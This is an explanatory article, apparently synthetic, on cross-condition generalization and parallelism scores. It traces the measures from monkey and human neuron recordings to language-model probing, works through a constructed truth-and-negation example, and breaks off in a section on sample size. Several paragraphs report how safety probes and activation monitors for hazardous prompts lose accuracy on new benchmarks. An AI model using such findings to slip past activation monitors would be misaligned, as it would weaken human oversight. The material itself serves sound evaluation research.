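# Cross-condition generalization and parallelism scores applied to language model activations

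## What an abstract representation is and how neuroscience came to measure it

Cross-condition generalization performance, the parallelism score and shattering dimensionality measure how a population of neurons encodes the variables of a task. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used them to test whether a brain area encodes a variable in an "abstract" format, meaning one that carries over from familiar situations to new ones. Since about 2025, researchers have applied the same measures to large language models to test whether a model encodes a property such as the truth of a statement in the same way across different kinds of text or in a separate way for each.

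A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every token position, the model computes a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and updates it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer takes this running vector as input and adds its own output to it. The running vector is called the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position, usually measured in the residual stream. It can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number in the vector. Neuroscientists describe the activity of a brain area in the same way, with one axis for each neuron's firing rate.

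Suppose a researcher collects statements that are either true or false and either affirmative or negated. Each of the four combinations, such as "true and negated", is a *condition* containing many different sentences. A *dichotomy* divides the conditions into two groups, and it is balanced if the groups are the same size. Four conditions allow three balanced dichotomies. One separates true statements from false ones, and another separates affirmative statements from negated ones. The third is a mixed dichotomy, which separates true affirmative and false negated statements from false affirmative and true negated ones.

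A *linear probe*, which neuroscientists call a linear decoder, is a simple classifier that reads a variable from activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary through the space of activations. Researchers use flat boundaries because a single downstream neuron can compute something close to a weighted sum with a threshold, so the next stage of processing can easily use whatever a linear probe can extract. A more powerful classifier might succeed by doing much of the computation itself.

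### Two demands on one code

Ordinary probing tests whether a probe can recover the variable from unseen examples that come from the same conditions as its training data. This is a weak test of abstraction. Bernardi and colleagues show why with a few arrangements of four points, each the average response in one condition.

If the four points lie at random positions in a space of many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any two of them from the other two, so a probe can read out every dichotomy, provided the noise is not too large. Truth is therefore decodable, but it is not abstract. When a probe learns to separate true from false on affirmative statements only, the negated statements are as likely to fall on the wrong side of its boundary as on the right one, because their positions are unrelated to those of the affirmative statements.

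At the other extreme, all the true statements sit at one point and all the false ones at another. A probe trained on affirmative statements then works perfectly on negated ones, but polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) can no longer be decoded, and neither can the mixed dichotomy.

A square with truth along one side and polarity along the other does better than either arrangement. Both variables carry over to new conditions, and a straight line can separate the two groups in every dichotomy except exclusive or, which pairs diagonally opposite corners. With two variables, that is one dichotomy out of three. Bernardi and colleagues note that as more variables multiply the conditions, the share of readable distinctions can fall exponentially.

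A brain needs the mixed distinctions whenever the right response depends on a combination of variables. If an animal should release a button for one picture and hold it for another, and the rule flips when the context changes, then the correct action is an exclusive or of picture and context. A readout that can only handle one variable at a time can't produce it. So a useful code should let a readout carry over to new situations and also let it draw many arbitrary distinctions.

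A representation can largely meet both demands at once. Moving the corners of the square out of their common plane makes the mixed dichotomy readable, while truth and polarity still generalize reasonably well. In the supplement to the published article, Bernardi and colleagues tested this with a cube of eight points in a 100-dimensional space, moving each corner in a random direction. When noise was low, some displacements gave nearly perfect generalization and nearly perfect readout of arbitrary dichotomies. When noise was five times higher, improving one worsened the other. The severity of the conflict therefore depends on both the geometry and the size of the noise relative to the distances between the points.

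### Monkeys, hidden contexts and 35 dichotomies

In the experiment behind these ideas, two rhesus monkeys performed a reversal-learning task. A monkey held down a button and saw one of four familiar fractal images for half a second. The correct response was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a drop of liquid for two of the images, but for the others it only spared the monkey a time-out and a repeat of the trial.

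After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct action switched for all four images, and the reward switched for two of them. Each set of rules is a *context*. On the trials in the analysis, no cue on the screen identified the context, so the monkeys could only infer it from recent events, and they did. They got the first image wrong right after a switch, but once they had experienced the new rule on one or more images, they responded better than chance to images they had not yet seen under that rule.

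Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, one for each combination of context, value (reward or no reward) and action (release or hold). There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, but choosing the other four gives the same split, so there are 35 balanced dichotomies. Context, value and action are three of them. Most of the others don't correspond to anything people have a word for. Bernardi and colleagues analysed all 35 in the same way to see whether the meaningful variables stood out.

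They recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. To the responses of these neurons they applied the following measures:

- *Cross-condition generalization performance* (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear probe on conditions left out of its training.
- The *parallelism score* (PS) is the average cosine similarity between the *coding directions* of one variable in different conditions, where a coding direction is the difference between the mean activations of two conditions that differ in that variable.
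- *Shattering dimensionality* (SD) is the average accuracy of linear probes over all balanced dichotomies.

Just before an image appeared, most of the 35 dichotomies were decodable in every area. SD was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate, against a chance level of 0.5. Very few dichotomies had a CCGP above chance, as estimated from randomized versions of the data. Most of those that did corresponded to named task variables. Context and the value of the previous trial were abstract in all three areas. The previous action was abstract in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary probe could decode it there.

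So several variables were abstract at once, while many arbitrary dichotomies could still be decoded. A perfect box, the eight-point version of the square, would not produce this combination. Bernardi and colleagues simulated such boxes, tuning the sides to match the CCGP of the real neurons, and SD was lower in every simulation than in the recordings. The neural code therefore looked more like the distorted square.

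The clearest case for distinguishing decoding from abstraction comes from the period after the image appeared, when a probe decoded context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9 but CCGP for context was at chance. In the anterior cingulate before the image appeared, decoding accuracy for context was also about 0.9, but CCGP was about 0.8. These two codes would have looked equivalent by decoding accuracy alone.

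It is less clear whether the monkeys needed the abstract format. On trials where they made mistakes, CCGP for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate, all statistically significant drops. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas. These drops were not significant, but in the two prefrontal areas they were nearly as large as the drops in CCGP, so much of the contrast in significance reflects how precisely the experiment could measure each quantity. Bernardi and colleagues also concede that an animal could in principle make inferences without an abstract code for context, by relying on a huge look-up table of trial sequences. In addition, the monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times, so the held-out conditions were new only in the sense that the probe had not been trained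 on them.

The same article also applied these measures to a small artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The network was trained on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4, so the experimenters knew which two variables training had made important. In the last hidden layer, parity and size were the only two of the 35 dichotomies with a CCGP significantly above chance, even though a probe could decode all 35 and SD was 0.96.

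### Human neurons during inference

The monkeys had trained on their task for a long time before the recordings began, so the data could not show how the abstract format arises. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues partly addressed this question in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (*Nature*, August 2024). They recorded more than 3,000 neurons across six brain areas while 17 people with epilepsy learned a similar task. The patients had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. Each image had a correct button, left or right, and a payment of 5 or 25 cents, both of which depended on a hidden context.

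Some patients inferred from one surprising error that all the rules had flipped, and others did not. *The shape of our thoughts* reports that hippocampal neurons encoded the hidden context only in sessions where the patient made this inference. The code was abstract, with above-chance CCGP for both context and stimulus. None of the other recorded areas, which included the amygdala and the medial frontal cortex, showed this pattern. In the monkeys, prefrontal areas had also encoded context abstractly. Differences in species, training and recording sites could all contribute to this discrepancy, and the two experiments cannot separate them.

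Patients who received the rules in words developed much the same hippocampal geometry as those who found the rules by trial and error, according to a news release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*. Comparing successful and unsuccessful sessions links the geometry to behaviour more closely than the monkey data did. This link is still a correlation, because nobody altered the geometry to see whether inference would get worse.

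Researchers still use CCGP, well beyond reversal tasks. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 hippocampal neurons while 21 people steered an avatar to chase fleeing prey on a screen. Linear decoders trained on one agent's position also worked for the positions of others, although the codes for different agents were mostly orthogonal.

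### From neurons to language models

Researchers apply the measures to a language model by treating each dimension of the activation as a neuron and each prompt as a trial. For example, in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave models a text version of the reversal task and took the activation at the token just before each response. They then grouped the activations into eight conditions by context, response and outcome, and listed the same 35 balanced dichotomies.

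Population responses are easier to measure in a language model than in a brain. Electrodes record only a few neurons at a time, so Bernardi and colleagues had to assemble each population response by drawing, for each neuron separately, a random trial from the same condition. This discards any correlation between neurons within a condition. In a language model, every dimension can be recorded for every prompt, so the correlations are preserved.

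A deeper difference is in the meaning of noise. A monkey's neurons fire differently each time it sees the same image in the same context. A language model's forward pass, the computation from input text to output, is deterministic, so the same text gives the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Chatbots give varying answers to the same question because, after the forward pass, the software randomly draws the next token from the probabilities the model has computed. Running a prompt a hundred times therefore adds no information about its condition.

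"Noise" within a condition is instead the variation between prompts: different subjects, wordings and sentence lengths that all count as, say, "true and negated". The researcher decides how much variation to include. Sentences from many sources give wider clouds of points than sentences from one rigid template. A probe's accuracy depends on the width of the clouds relative to the distance between them, so two teams could study the same layer of the same model and get different scores because one of them wrote more varied prompts. The variation also need not be equal in all directions. If half the sentences concern cities and half concern chemical elements, the cloud for each condition will probably be stretched along the direction that separates those topics.

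### A constructed example

An artificial case with known quantities makes it possible to follow the measures by hand. Let *s* and *c* be two binary variables that each take the value +1 or −1. For concreteness, *s* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *c* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), a theoretical study of how such geometry arises in training, indexes its representations in the same way, by a variable of interest and a context. Let the mean activation in each condition be

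*s*·**u** + *c*·**v** + *s*·*c*·**w**

where **u**, **v** and **w** are vectors at right angles to one another, of lengths 2, 2 and 1. The activation for a single prompt is the mean for its condition plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The means are as follows, with coordinates measured along **u**, **v** and **w**.

| Condition | *s* | *c* | Mean activation | Coordinates |
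|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +1 | **u** + **v** + **w** | (2, 2, 1) |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | **u** − **v** − **w** | (2, −2, −1) |
| False, affirmative | −1 | +1 | −**u** + **v** − **w** | (−2, 2, −1) |
| False, negated | −1 | −1 | −**u** − **v** + **w** | (−2, −2, 1) |

When **w** is zero, the step from the false mean to the true mean is 2**u** for both affirmative and negated statements. These two steps are equal and parallel, so the four means form a parallelogram. Because **u** and **v** are also perpendicular and of equal length, this parallelogram is a square with sides of length 4.

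Adding **w** back changes the step from false to true to 2**u** + 2**w** for affirmative statements and 2**u** − 2**w** for negated ones, so the two coding directions for truth are no longer parallel. Two opposite corners of the square move up by 1 and the other two move down by 1, so the four points no longer lie in a plane.

The vector **w** is the *interaction component*, the part of the means that depends on both variables jointly and that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. Adding the means of the two conditions in which *s* and *c* agree, then subtracting the means of the two in which they differ, cancels the terms in **u** and **v** and leaves 4**w**. If each mean were one vector depending only on truth plus another depending only on polarity, the same calculation would give zero. The formula can fit any four mean activations once a constant vector is added for their common average.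 Only the right angles, the lengths and the uniform noise are choices made for convenience.

The mixed dichotomy depends on **w** alone. Without **w**, its two groups have the same average, at the centre of the square, so no linear probe can tell them apart. Adding **w** moves them 2 units apart along that direction, half the distance between true and false along **u**. In this example, the product *s*·*c* is +1 if a sentence would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 if it would be false. "Paris is not in Germany" is true and negated, so *s*·*c* is −1, and it is false that Paris is in Germany. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so *s*·*c* is +1, and it is true that Paris is in France. A model that linearly encodes both this product and the truth of the whole sentence has an interaction component.

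## Cross-condition generalization performance, step by step

CCGP is an average of test accuracies. For a given dichotomy, the computation runs as follows.

1. Choose one or more conditions on each side of the dichotomy for training, and set the other conditions aside. This choice is a *split*.
2. Train a linear probe on prompts from the training conditions.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on prompts from the conditions set aside.
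4. Repeat for every split of the same size and average the accuracies.

Ordinary cross-validation holds out prompts instead, say a fifth of them at random, so every condition appears in both training and test.

The two procedures can disagree, as they did for context in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, found that the gap between their results can also differ between animals that perform equally well. Two monkeys had to repeat their last choice or switch, depending on which picture they saw, and an ordinary probe could decode this rule in both. While the picture was on screen, CCGP for the rule was at chance in one monkey, but in the second it was higher than for any other variable.

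### The constructed example, split by split

In the constructed example, a truth probe trained on affirmative statements separates a cloud centred at (2, 2, 1) from one centred at (−2, 2, −1). The noise is equal in all directions, so the best probe points from one centre to the other, along (4, 0, 2), with its threshold halfway between them. Each centre lies 2.24 standard deviations from the boundary, which gives an accuracy of 0.987 on new affirmative statements.

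For negated statements, the centres are (2, −2, −1) and (−2, −2, 1). The truth component still moves each centre toward the correct side of the boundary, but the interaction component now moves it the other way. Each centre therefore lies only 1.34 standard deviations from the boundary, and accuracy falls to 0.910. The separation is 60% of its former size, and this ratio equals the cosine of the angle between the two coding directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) derives the same rule for probes moved from one model to its successor.

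The other two kinds of training set are less natural. Suppose we train the probe to separate true affirmative statements from false negated ones. These differ equally in truth and polarity, so the probe points along (4, 4, 0) and weights both variables the same. For a true negated statement, being true raises the probe's score as much as being negated lowers it. The clouds of true negated and false affirmative statements are therefore both centered on the boundary, and the probe's accuracy on them is at chance.

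| Training conditions | Test conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True affirmative, false affirmative | True negated, false negated | 0.910 |
| True negated, false negated | True affirmative, false affirmative | 0.910 |
| True affirmative, false negated | True negated, false affirmative | 0.500 |
| True negated, false affirmative | True affirmative, false negated | 0.500 |

The average is 0.705, but no single split scores close to that. A probe trained on all four conditions would score 0.977 in ordinary cross-validation.

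### Why the choice of splits matters

In the first two rows of the table, the training conditions differ only in truth. A split of this kind is *matched*. In the last two rows, the conditions also differ in polarity, and the training data doesn't show which of the two variables the probe should learn. If the probe fails on these splits, that is only weak evidence about whether the model has a shared direction for truth.

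Some researchers use only matched splits. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) train a decoder with all the other variables held at fixed values, test it at every other setting of those variables, and average over the choice of training setting. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* uses the same convention with two variables, averaging the two directions of transfer. Under this convention, truth in the constructed example has a CCGP of 0.910.

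Bernardi and colleagues average over all splits, matched or not. They point out that a perfect square with little noise then scores only 0.75 for each of its two variables, because half the splits score 1 and the other half 0.5. A CCGP of 0.75 could therefore mean a perfect square under this convention, but rather poor transfer if only matched splits are averaged. The all-splits convention is still useful because it treats all 35 dichotomies in the monkey task alike. Most of them have no name, and an unnamed grouping has no obvious set of "other variables" to hold fixed.

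The penalty for mismatched splits also depends on how many conditions the probe trains on. With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained on three from each side of a dichotomy and tested on the fourth from each, which gives 16 possible splits. On a cube with little noise, all 16 score 1, because every training set contains at least two pairs of conditions that differ only in the variable of interest. If the probe trained on one condition from each side of the same cube, the average would drop to 0.75. The representation is identical in both cases, so a published CCGP means little without the number of training conditions and the rule for choosing them.

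### Scores well below 0.5

In the constructed example, the mixed dichotomy given by the product *s*·*c* scores 0.09 on each of its four splits. Suppose the probe trains only on true statements, where the product is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The two clouds differ by 4 units in polarity and by 2 along the interaction component, so the probe relies mostly on polarity. Among false statements, the negated ones have a product of +1, so the probe is wrong 91% of the time.

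A score like this is evidence of structure. Reversing all the probe's answers would give 91% accuracy, and a probe trained on all four conditions could use the interaction component to reach about 0.84. On a matched split with equal numbers in each class, a model that didn't encode the variable at all would score about 0.5. A score far below that means the coding direction in the test conditions points at least partly the opposite way. *How are linear representations learned?* calls this negative alignment. Truth probes tested on negated statements sometimes behave like this.

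Chericoni and colleagues trained a linear decoder on activity in the human hippocampus to tell whether the player's own avatar was on the left or right of the screen. When tested on the prey's side of the screen instead, the decoder scored 0.73 for the prey the player was chasing and 0.32 for the prey the player was ignoring. Both scores were far from those obtained with shuffled labels, and the researchers interpret the 0.32 as an inverted decoding axis. This interpretation requires that the avatar and the ignored prey were not usually on opposite sides of the screen, because otherwise a decoder that still tracked the avatar's position would also score below 0.5.

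Mismatched splits can push the average below 0.5 even when no direction is reversed. If we remove truth and the interaction component from the constructed example, the activations encode only polarity. The matched splits then score 0.5, as they should when the activations don't encode truth. But a probe trained to separate true affirmative statements from false negated ones learns polarity, so it labels true negated statements "false" and false affirmative ones "true". It scores 0.02, and the average over the four splits is 0.26.

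This may explain why Zeng and Wang report a CCGP of only 0.29 for context in the lower layers of their language models. In their task, each of four nonsense words occurs in one condition per context. With one condition held out from each context, 12 of the 16 splits hold out different words in the two contexts, so the word held out from one context still appears in the other's training data. Lower layers encode word identity strongly, and a probe that relies on it will assign the held-out word to the wrong context. Zeng and Wang avoid this problem in a second analysis, which trains on two words in both contexts and tests on the other two in both contexts.

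### The right direction with the wrong threshold

A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and either can fail to generalize to a new condition. The constructed example has no threshold problem because its vectors are at right angles, so a change of polarity doesn't move the clouds along the truth direction. Suppose instead that **v** makes an angle of 60 degrees with **u** and **w** is zero. The four centres then form a slanted parallelogram. The step from false to true is the same for affirmative and negated statements, but all the negated statements have moved 2 units towards "false".

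A probe trained on affirmative statements puts its threshold midway between the clouds of true and false statements. Applied to negated statements, it labels nearly all the false ones correctly, but the true ones are centred on the threshold, so it labels half of them false. Accuracy falls from 0.977 to 0.75, although the direction has transferred perfectly. Bernardi and colleagues mention the parallelogram as a case where parallel coding directions do not guarantee good generalization.

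One way to detect this is to compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) in the held-out conditions. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. It doesn't use a threshold, so shifting all the scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged. For the parallelogram, the AUROC on negated statements is 0.998. It is 0.5 for the mismatched splits in the table above, because the probe's direction doesn't separate true statements from false ones there.

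Re-centring is the other common check. The researcher subtracts the mean activation of the held-out conditions from the activation of each held-out prompt, does the same for the training conditions, and applies the probe again. In the parallelogram, this restores the accuracy to 0.977. Re-centring works only if true and false statements are equally common in both sets, because otherwise the mean lies closer to the larger class and subtracting it introduces a new shift.

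If the clouds have the same shape, a shift alone can lower accuracy to 0.5 but no further, provided that the test set contains equal numbers from both classes. Accuracy reliably below 0.5 on such a test set suggests that the direction differs between conditions.

Both failures can occur together, and repairing one can hide the other. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect hazardous requests in two models that process images and text. They set the threshold to give false alarms on 5% of harmless requests. When they moved the probes from one benchmark to another, the false-alarm rate rose to between 55% and 79.5%. Resetting the threshold on harmless examples from the new benchmark brought the rate back to about 5%, though they checked the new threshold on the same examples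 they had used to set it. The probes still separated hazardous from harmless requests poorly, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.67 across both directions of transfer. Even the best threshold chosen using the test labels caught 7% to 15% of the hazards on average, compared with 34% to 89% for probes trained on the target benchmark.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a milder case in language models. Five classifiers of risky prompts had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad test. On 70 closely matched pairs of prompts, AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, and between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless prompts scored above the old threshold. Choosing a new threshold from labelled pairs still left an error of 23% to 33%. So the old threshold was badly placed for these pairs, and the classifiers had also become worse at ranking risky prompts above harmless ones.

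AUROC can mislead when scores from several held-out sets are pooled. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained each of its probes of a Llama model on all but one of 29 datasets and tested it on the one left out. For a small nonlinear probe, the average of the separate AUROCs was 0.844, but pooling all the scores into one AUROC gave 0.747. The probe ranked prompts well within each dataset, but its scores weren't comparable across datasets. Pooling therefore brings back the threshold problem, and anyone who wants to test the direction alone should compute AUROC for each held-out set and then average the results.

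*Latent Undertow* nevertheless favours accuracy at a fixed threshold for judging a monitor that has to work on new data without labelled examples, which is sensible for that purpose. But this accuracy also depends on whether the threshold carries over between conditions, so it is better to report both accuracy and AUROC when testing whether a model represents truth along the same direction in different conditions.

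### Probe, scaling and data

Bernardi and colleagues used a *support vector machine*, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Logistic regression fits weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible. A difference-of-means probe simply subtracts one class average from the other. When each class is a single round cloud and data are plentiful, all three methods find nearly the same direction. If the clouds are stretched, for instance along a direction separating cities from chemical elements, the support vector machine and logistic regression tilt away from that direction, but the difference of means does not. The tilt improves accuracy in the training conditions but may reduce it in conditions where the clouds have a different shape.

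The choice of classifier matters even without noise when training uses several conditions. For example, suppose eight conditions sit at the corners of a box whose sides for the other two variables are 1.5 times as long as the side for the variable of interest, and one condition from each class is held out. A support vector machine scores 1 on all 16 splits. The difference of means gets both held-out conditions wrong in the four splits where they differ in both of the other variables, because leaving them out makes the class averages differ in those variables too, so its CCGP is 0.75.

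Accuracy in the training conditions poorly predicts which probe or representation will transfer. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared 15 image encoders using several linear classifiers. All the classifiers did very well on the original data, but the encoders' ranking on that data correlated only weakly (0.13 to 0.38) with their ranking on the most different dataset. When transfer fails, repeating the test with different strengths of *regularization*, the penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting noise, can show whether a badly chosen penalty is the cause. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* (2026) did this for decoders trained on brain responses to real motion and tested on illusory motion, and vice versa. Accuracy stayed at chance across eight orders of magnitude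 of the penalty setting, which ruled out that explanation.

Standardization, which is easy to overlook, means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation so that dimensions with large values don't dominate the probe. Bernardi and colleagues standardized each recorded neuron but not the units of their simulated network. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches the space unevenly, which changes the angles between coding directions. Subtracting a separate mean for each condition re-centres the data and removes any threshold shift before it can be measured.

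Comparing CCGP with ordinary decoding accuracy also requires equal amounts of training data, or the gap may only reflect a better-trained probe. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* therefore equalizes the amounts of training and test data. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* makes the comparison more directly, by testing the same decoder on unseen trials from the condition it was trained on and on trials from the other condition.

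The within-condition score in that comparison also needs care, because prompts that share content can inflate it. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one probe detected 88% of hazards when the same photograph could appear in both training and test data, and 30% when all the test photographs were new. The equivalent precaution for text is to keep all statements about, for example, Paris and France together in either the training set or the test set, whatever their wording or polarity.

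## The parallelism score and its relation to generalization

CCGP depends on the classifier, its settings and the number of training conditions. The parallelism score (PS) avoids these choices because it uses only the mean activation in each condition. For one binary variable among several, such as truth, Alleman and colleagues measure the coding direction at each combination of values of the other variables, then average the cosine similarity over all pairs of these directions.

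A score of 1 means that the step from false to true always points the same way, and 0 means that the steps have no direction in common on average. The lowest possible score is −1 with two coding directions but −1/3 with four, because four vectors cannot all be opposite to one another.

In the constructed example, the coding directions for truth are (4, 0, 2) among affirmative statements and (4, 0, −2) among negated ones. Their dot product is 16 − 4 = 12 and each has a squared length of 20, so PS is 12/20 = 0.6. For the product *s*·*c*, which had a CCGP of 0.09, the coding directions are (0, 4, 2) among true statements and (0, −4, 2) among false ones, so PS is −12/20 = −0.6.

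### Which conditions to pair

When a dichotomy has no name, there are no obvious other variables to hold fixed when pairing conditions across its two sides, so for the monkey task Bernardi and colleagues tried every pairing. With four conditions on each side, there are 24 ways to match them one to one. Each pairing gives four coding directions, and therefore six cosines between directions to average. PS is the highest of the 24 averages. They did the same for named variables such as context, rather than assume that pairing the same picture across contexts would give the most parallel directions.

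The number of pairings grows very fast, to 40,320 for 16 conditions. Taking the maximum also raises the score that chance alone would produce.

A subtler problem is that the pairing with the highest PS may not be the one the researcher intended. In the constructed example, the crossed pairing, which pairs true affirmative statements with false negated ones, gives a PS of 0 for truth, so the maximum is still the matched value of 0.6. But if the model encodes polarity only weakly, so that **v** has length 0.5 instead of 2, the crossed pairing gives 0.88 and becomes the maximum, while the matched pairing still gives 0.6. When the variables have names, the matched average is easier to interpret.

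Computing the parallelism score takes one more step when a variable has more than two values. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, scanned people's brains while they followed instructions built from three rules. The rules specified which feature to attend to, which logical test to apply to it, and which finger to respond with. Each rule had four possible values, giving 64 combinations.

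To score the logical rule, they took two of its values at a time, for example "both" and "either". There are 16 combinations of the other two rules, so each such contrast has 16 coding directions. They scored each contrast from the cosines between these directions and then averaged over all the contrasts for that rule. (Their printed formula divides the sum of the cosines by 16, not by the number of pairs, which would allow scores well above 1. Since they describe a value near 1 as highly parallel, they presumably meant an average.)

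In the brain regions where the score was significant, it averaged 0.15 for the sensory rule, 0.22 for the logical rule and 0.29 for the motor rule. These values are low given that participants got 84% of trials right on unpractised combinations, where guessing would give 25%. Ito and colleagues also trained small artificial networks on simpler tasks before testing them on the full one. During this pretraining, PS was highly correlated with accuracy on the untrained full task. That supports a link between the two but doesn't show that parallelism caused the improvement, because many things change together as a network trains.

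### How much interaction a score implies

For two binary variables, PS has a simple relation to the interaction component. The coding directions for truth are 2(**u** + **w**) and 2(**u** − **w**). If **u** and **w** are at right angles, the dot product is 4(|**u**|² − |**w**|²) and both squared lengths are 4(|**u**|² + |**w**|²). Dividing one by the other gives

PS = (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*), where *r* = |**w**|² / |**u**|².

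In the example, *r* is 1/4, so PS is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, as before. For the product *s*·*c*, **w** is the shared component and **v** is the one that reverses, so *r* is 4 and PS is −0.6.

*How are linear representations learned?* derives this identity and calls the interaction component "noise", although this component is part of the condition means, not variation between prompts.

Inverting the identity converts a published PS into the length of the interaction component relative to the shared one. Even at a PS of 0.8, the interaction component is a third as long as the shared component. It is 58% as long at 0.5 and equally long at 0.

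The identity holds only when **w** is perpendicular to **u**. Suppose **w** has length 1 but lies along **u**. The step from false to true then has length 6 for affirmative statements and 2 for negated ones, both in the same direction. PS is 1, although the identity would give 0.6. PS does not detect an interaction that changes only the size of the step.

PS is also related to the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. A formal version requires that changing only the concept always shifts the activation by a positive multiple of one common vector. For example, the step from "queen" to "king" should be parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". The multiple must be positive because two opposite steps lie on the same line but would give a probe opposite answers. *How are linear representations learned?* proves that,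 for condition means, this requirement is equivalent to a PS of exactly 1. PS therefore measures how closely the condition means meet the requirement.

### From the angle to the accuracy of a probe

Proposition 1 of the same paper says how many errors a probe will make when it moves from one condition to another:

error ≈ Φ(−(*L* / 2σ) × PS)

Here *L* is the length of the coding direction in the test conditions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the probe's direction, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

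Once the test activations are centred on the midpoint between their two class means, each mean lies half the length of the coding direction from that midpoint. Projecting the means onto the probe multiplies this distance by the cosine between the training and test directions, which is the PS. Dividing by σ gives the distance to the boundary in standard deviations, and Φ converts it to an error rate.

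In the constructed example, *L* is √20 ≈ 4.47 and σ is 1, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.910, the same as on the matched splits. The formula also closely followed the measured transfer error in a simulated deep network trained on synthetic data.

It relies on several assumptions:

- The probe is the difference of the two class means in the training conditions, not a support vector machine or logistic regression.
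- The probe's scores on the test prompts follow a roughly normal distribution, with the same spread in both classes.
- The researcher re-centres the test activations on the midpoint of the two test classes.

Re-centring removes the threshold problem. For the slanted parallelogram in the previous section, where PS is 1, the formula therefore gives too high an accuracy for a probe that keeps its old threshold.

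### Equal parallelism, unequal transfer

The formula includes the length of the test coding direction and the noise along the probe, neither of which affects PS. Changing either one in the constructed example leaves PS at 0.6 but changes transfer accuracy considerably. The last column below is for the linear probe most accurate on the training conditions, which logistic regression finds given enough data.

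| Constructed example | PS for truth | Transfer, difference of means | Transfer, best probe on training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.6 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| All means half as far apart | 0.6 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Noise three times larger along **w** | 0.6 | 0.797 | 0.972 |
| Noise three times larger along **u** | 0.6 | 0.689 | 0.322 |

In the third row, adding noise improves transfer because the noise lies along the interaction component, the part of the code that causes errors on negated statements. The best probe gives this component little weight because it is noisy. In the fourth row, the noise lies along the shared component instead. The best probe then gives more weight to the less noisy interaction component and misclassifies two thirds of the negated statements. So a clearly positive PS is compatible with a CCGP well below 0.5.

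One remedy is to rescale the activations so that the noise is equal in every direction before computing the cosine. This gives a PS of 0.95 in the third row and −0.38 in the fourth, consistent with the best probe's results. However, estimating the noise covariance in thousands of dimensions takes many prompts.

PS is also symmetric, whereas transfer need not be. Suppose the step from false to true is 6 units long for affirmative statements and 2 for negated ones, with PS equal to 1. A probe trained on negated statements has an accuracy of 0.999 on affirmative ones, but a probe trained on affirmative statements has an accuracy of only 0.841 on negated ones, where the true and false clouds overlap. The four condition means form a trapezoid in this case. Bernardi and colleagues warn about this shape and note that the other variable, here polarity, will then have a lower PS. In this example it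 is 0.6.

Transfer can also be excellent when PS is low. If the classes in the test conditions are 50 standard deviations apart, a PS of 0.1 still leaves each class 2.5 standard deviations from the boundary, which gives an accuracy of 0.994. Alleman and colleagues saw something similar in small trained networks, where several large differences in PS occurred without matching differences in CCGP. They suggest that decoding may have been easier in those cases. *How are linear representations learned?* reports that altering one step of the computation in Gemma 4, an open language model, raised PS for all 18 bilingual concepts tested but raised probe accuracy by only about one percentage point on average.

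In the monkey recordings, PS and CCGP mostly agreed. Before the picture appeared, context, value and action had the highest PS in both prefrontal areas, and in the hippocampus both PS and CCGP for action were no better than chance. The two scores are likely to agree when all the variables share the same noise and have steps of similar length. Noise and step length can both change between layers of a language model, so a rise in one score is weak evidence of a rise in the other.

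### Too few prompts in too many dimensions

So far we have assumed that the condition means are exact. In practice they are averages over a limited number of prompts, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the resulting error can make the measurement useless.

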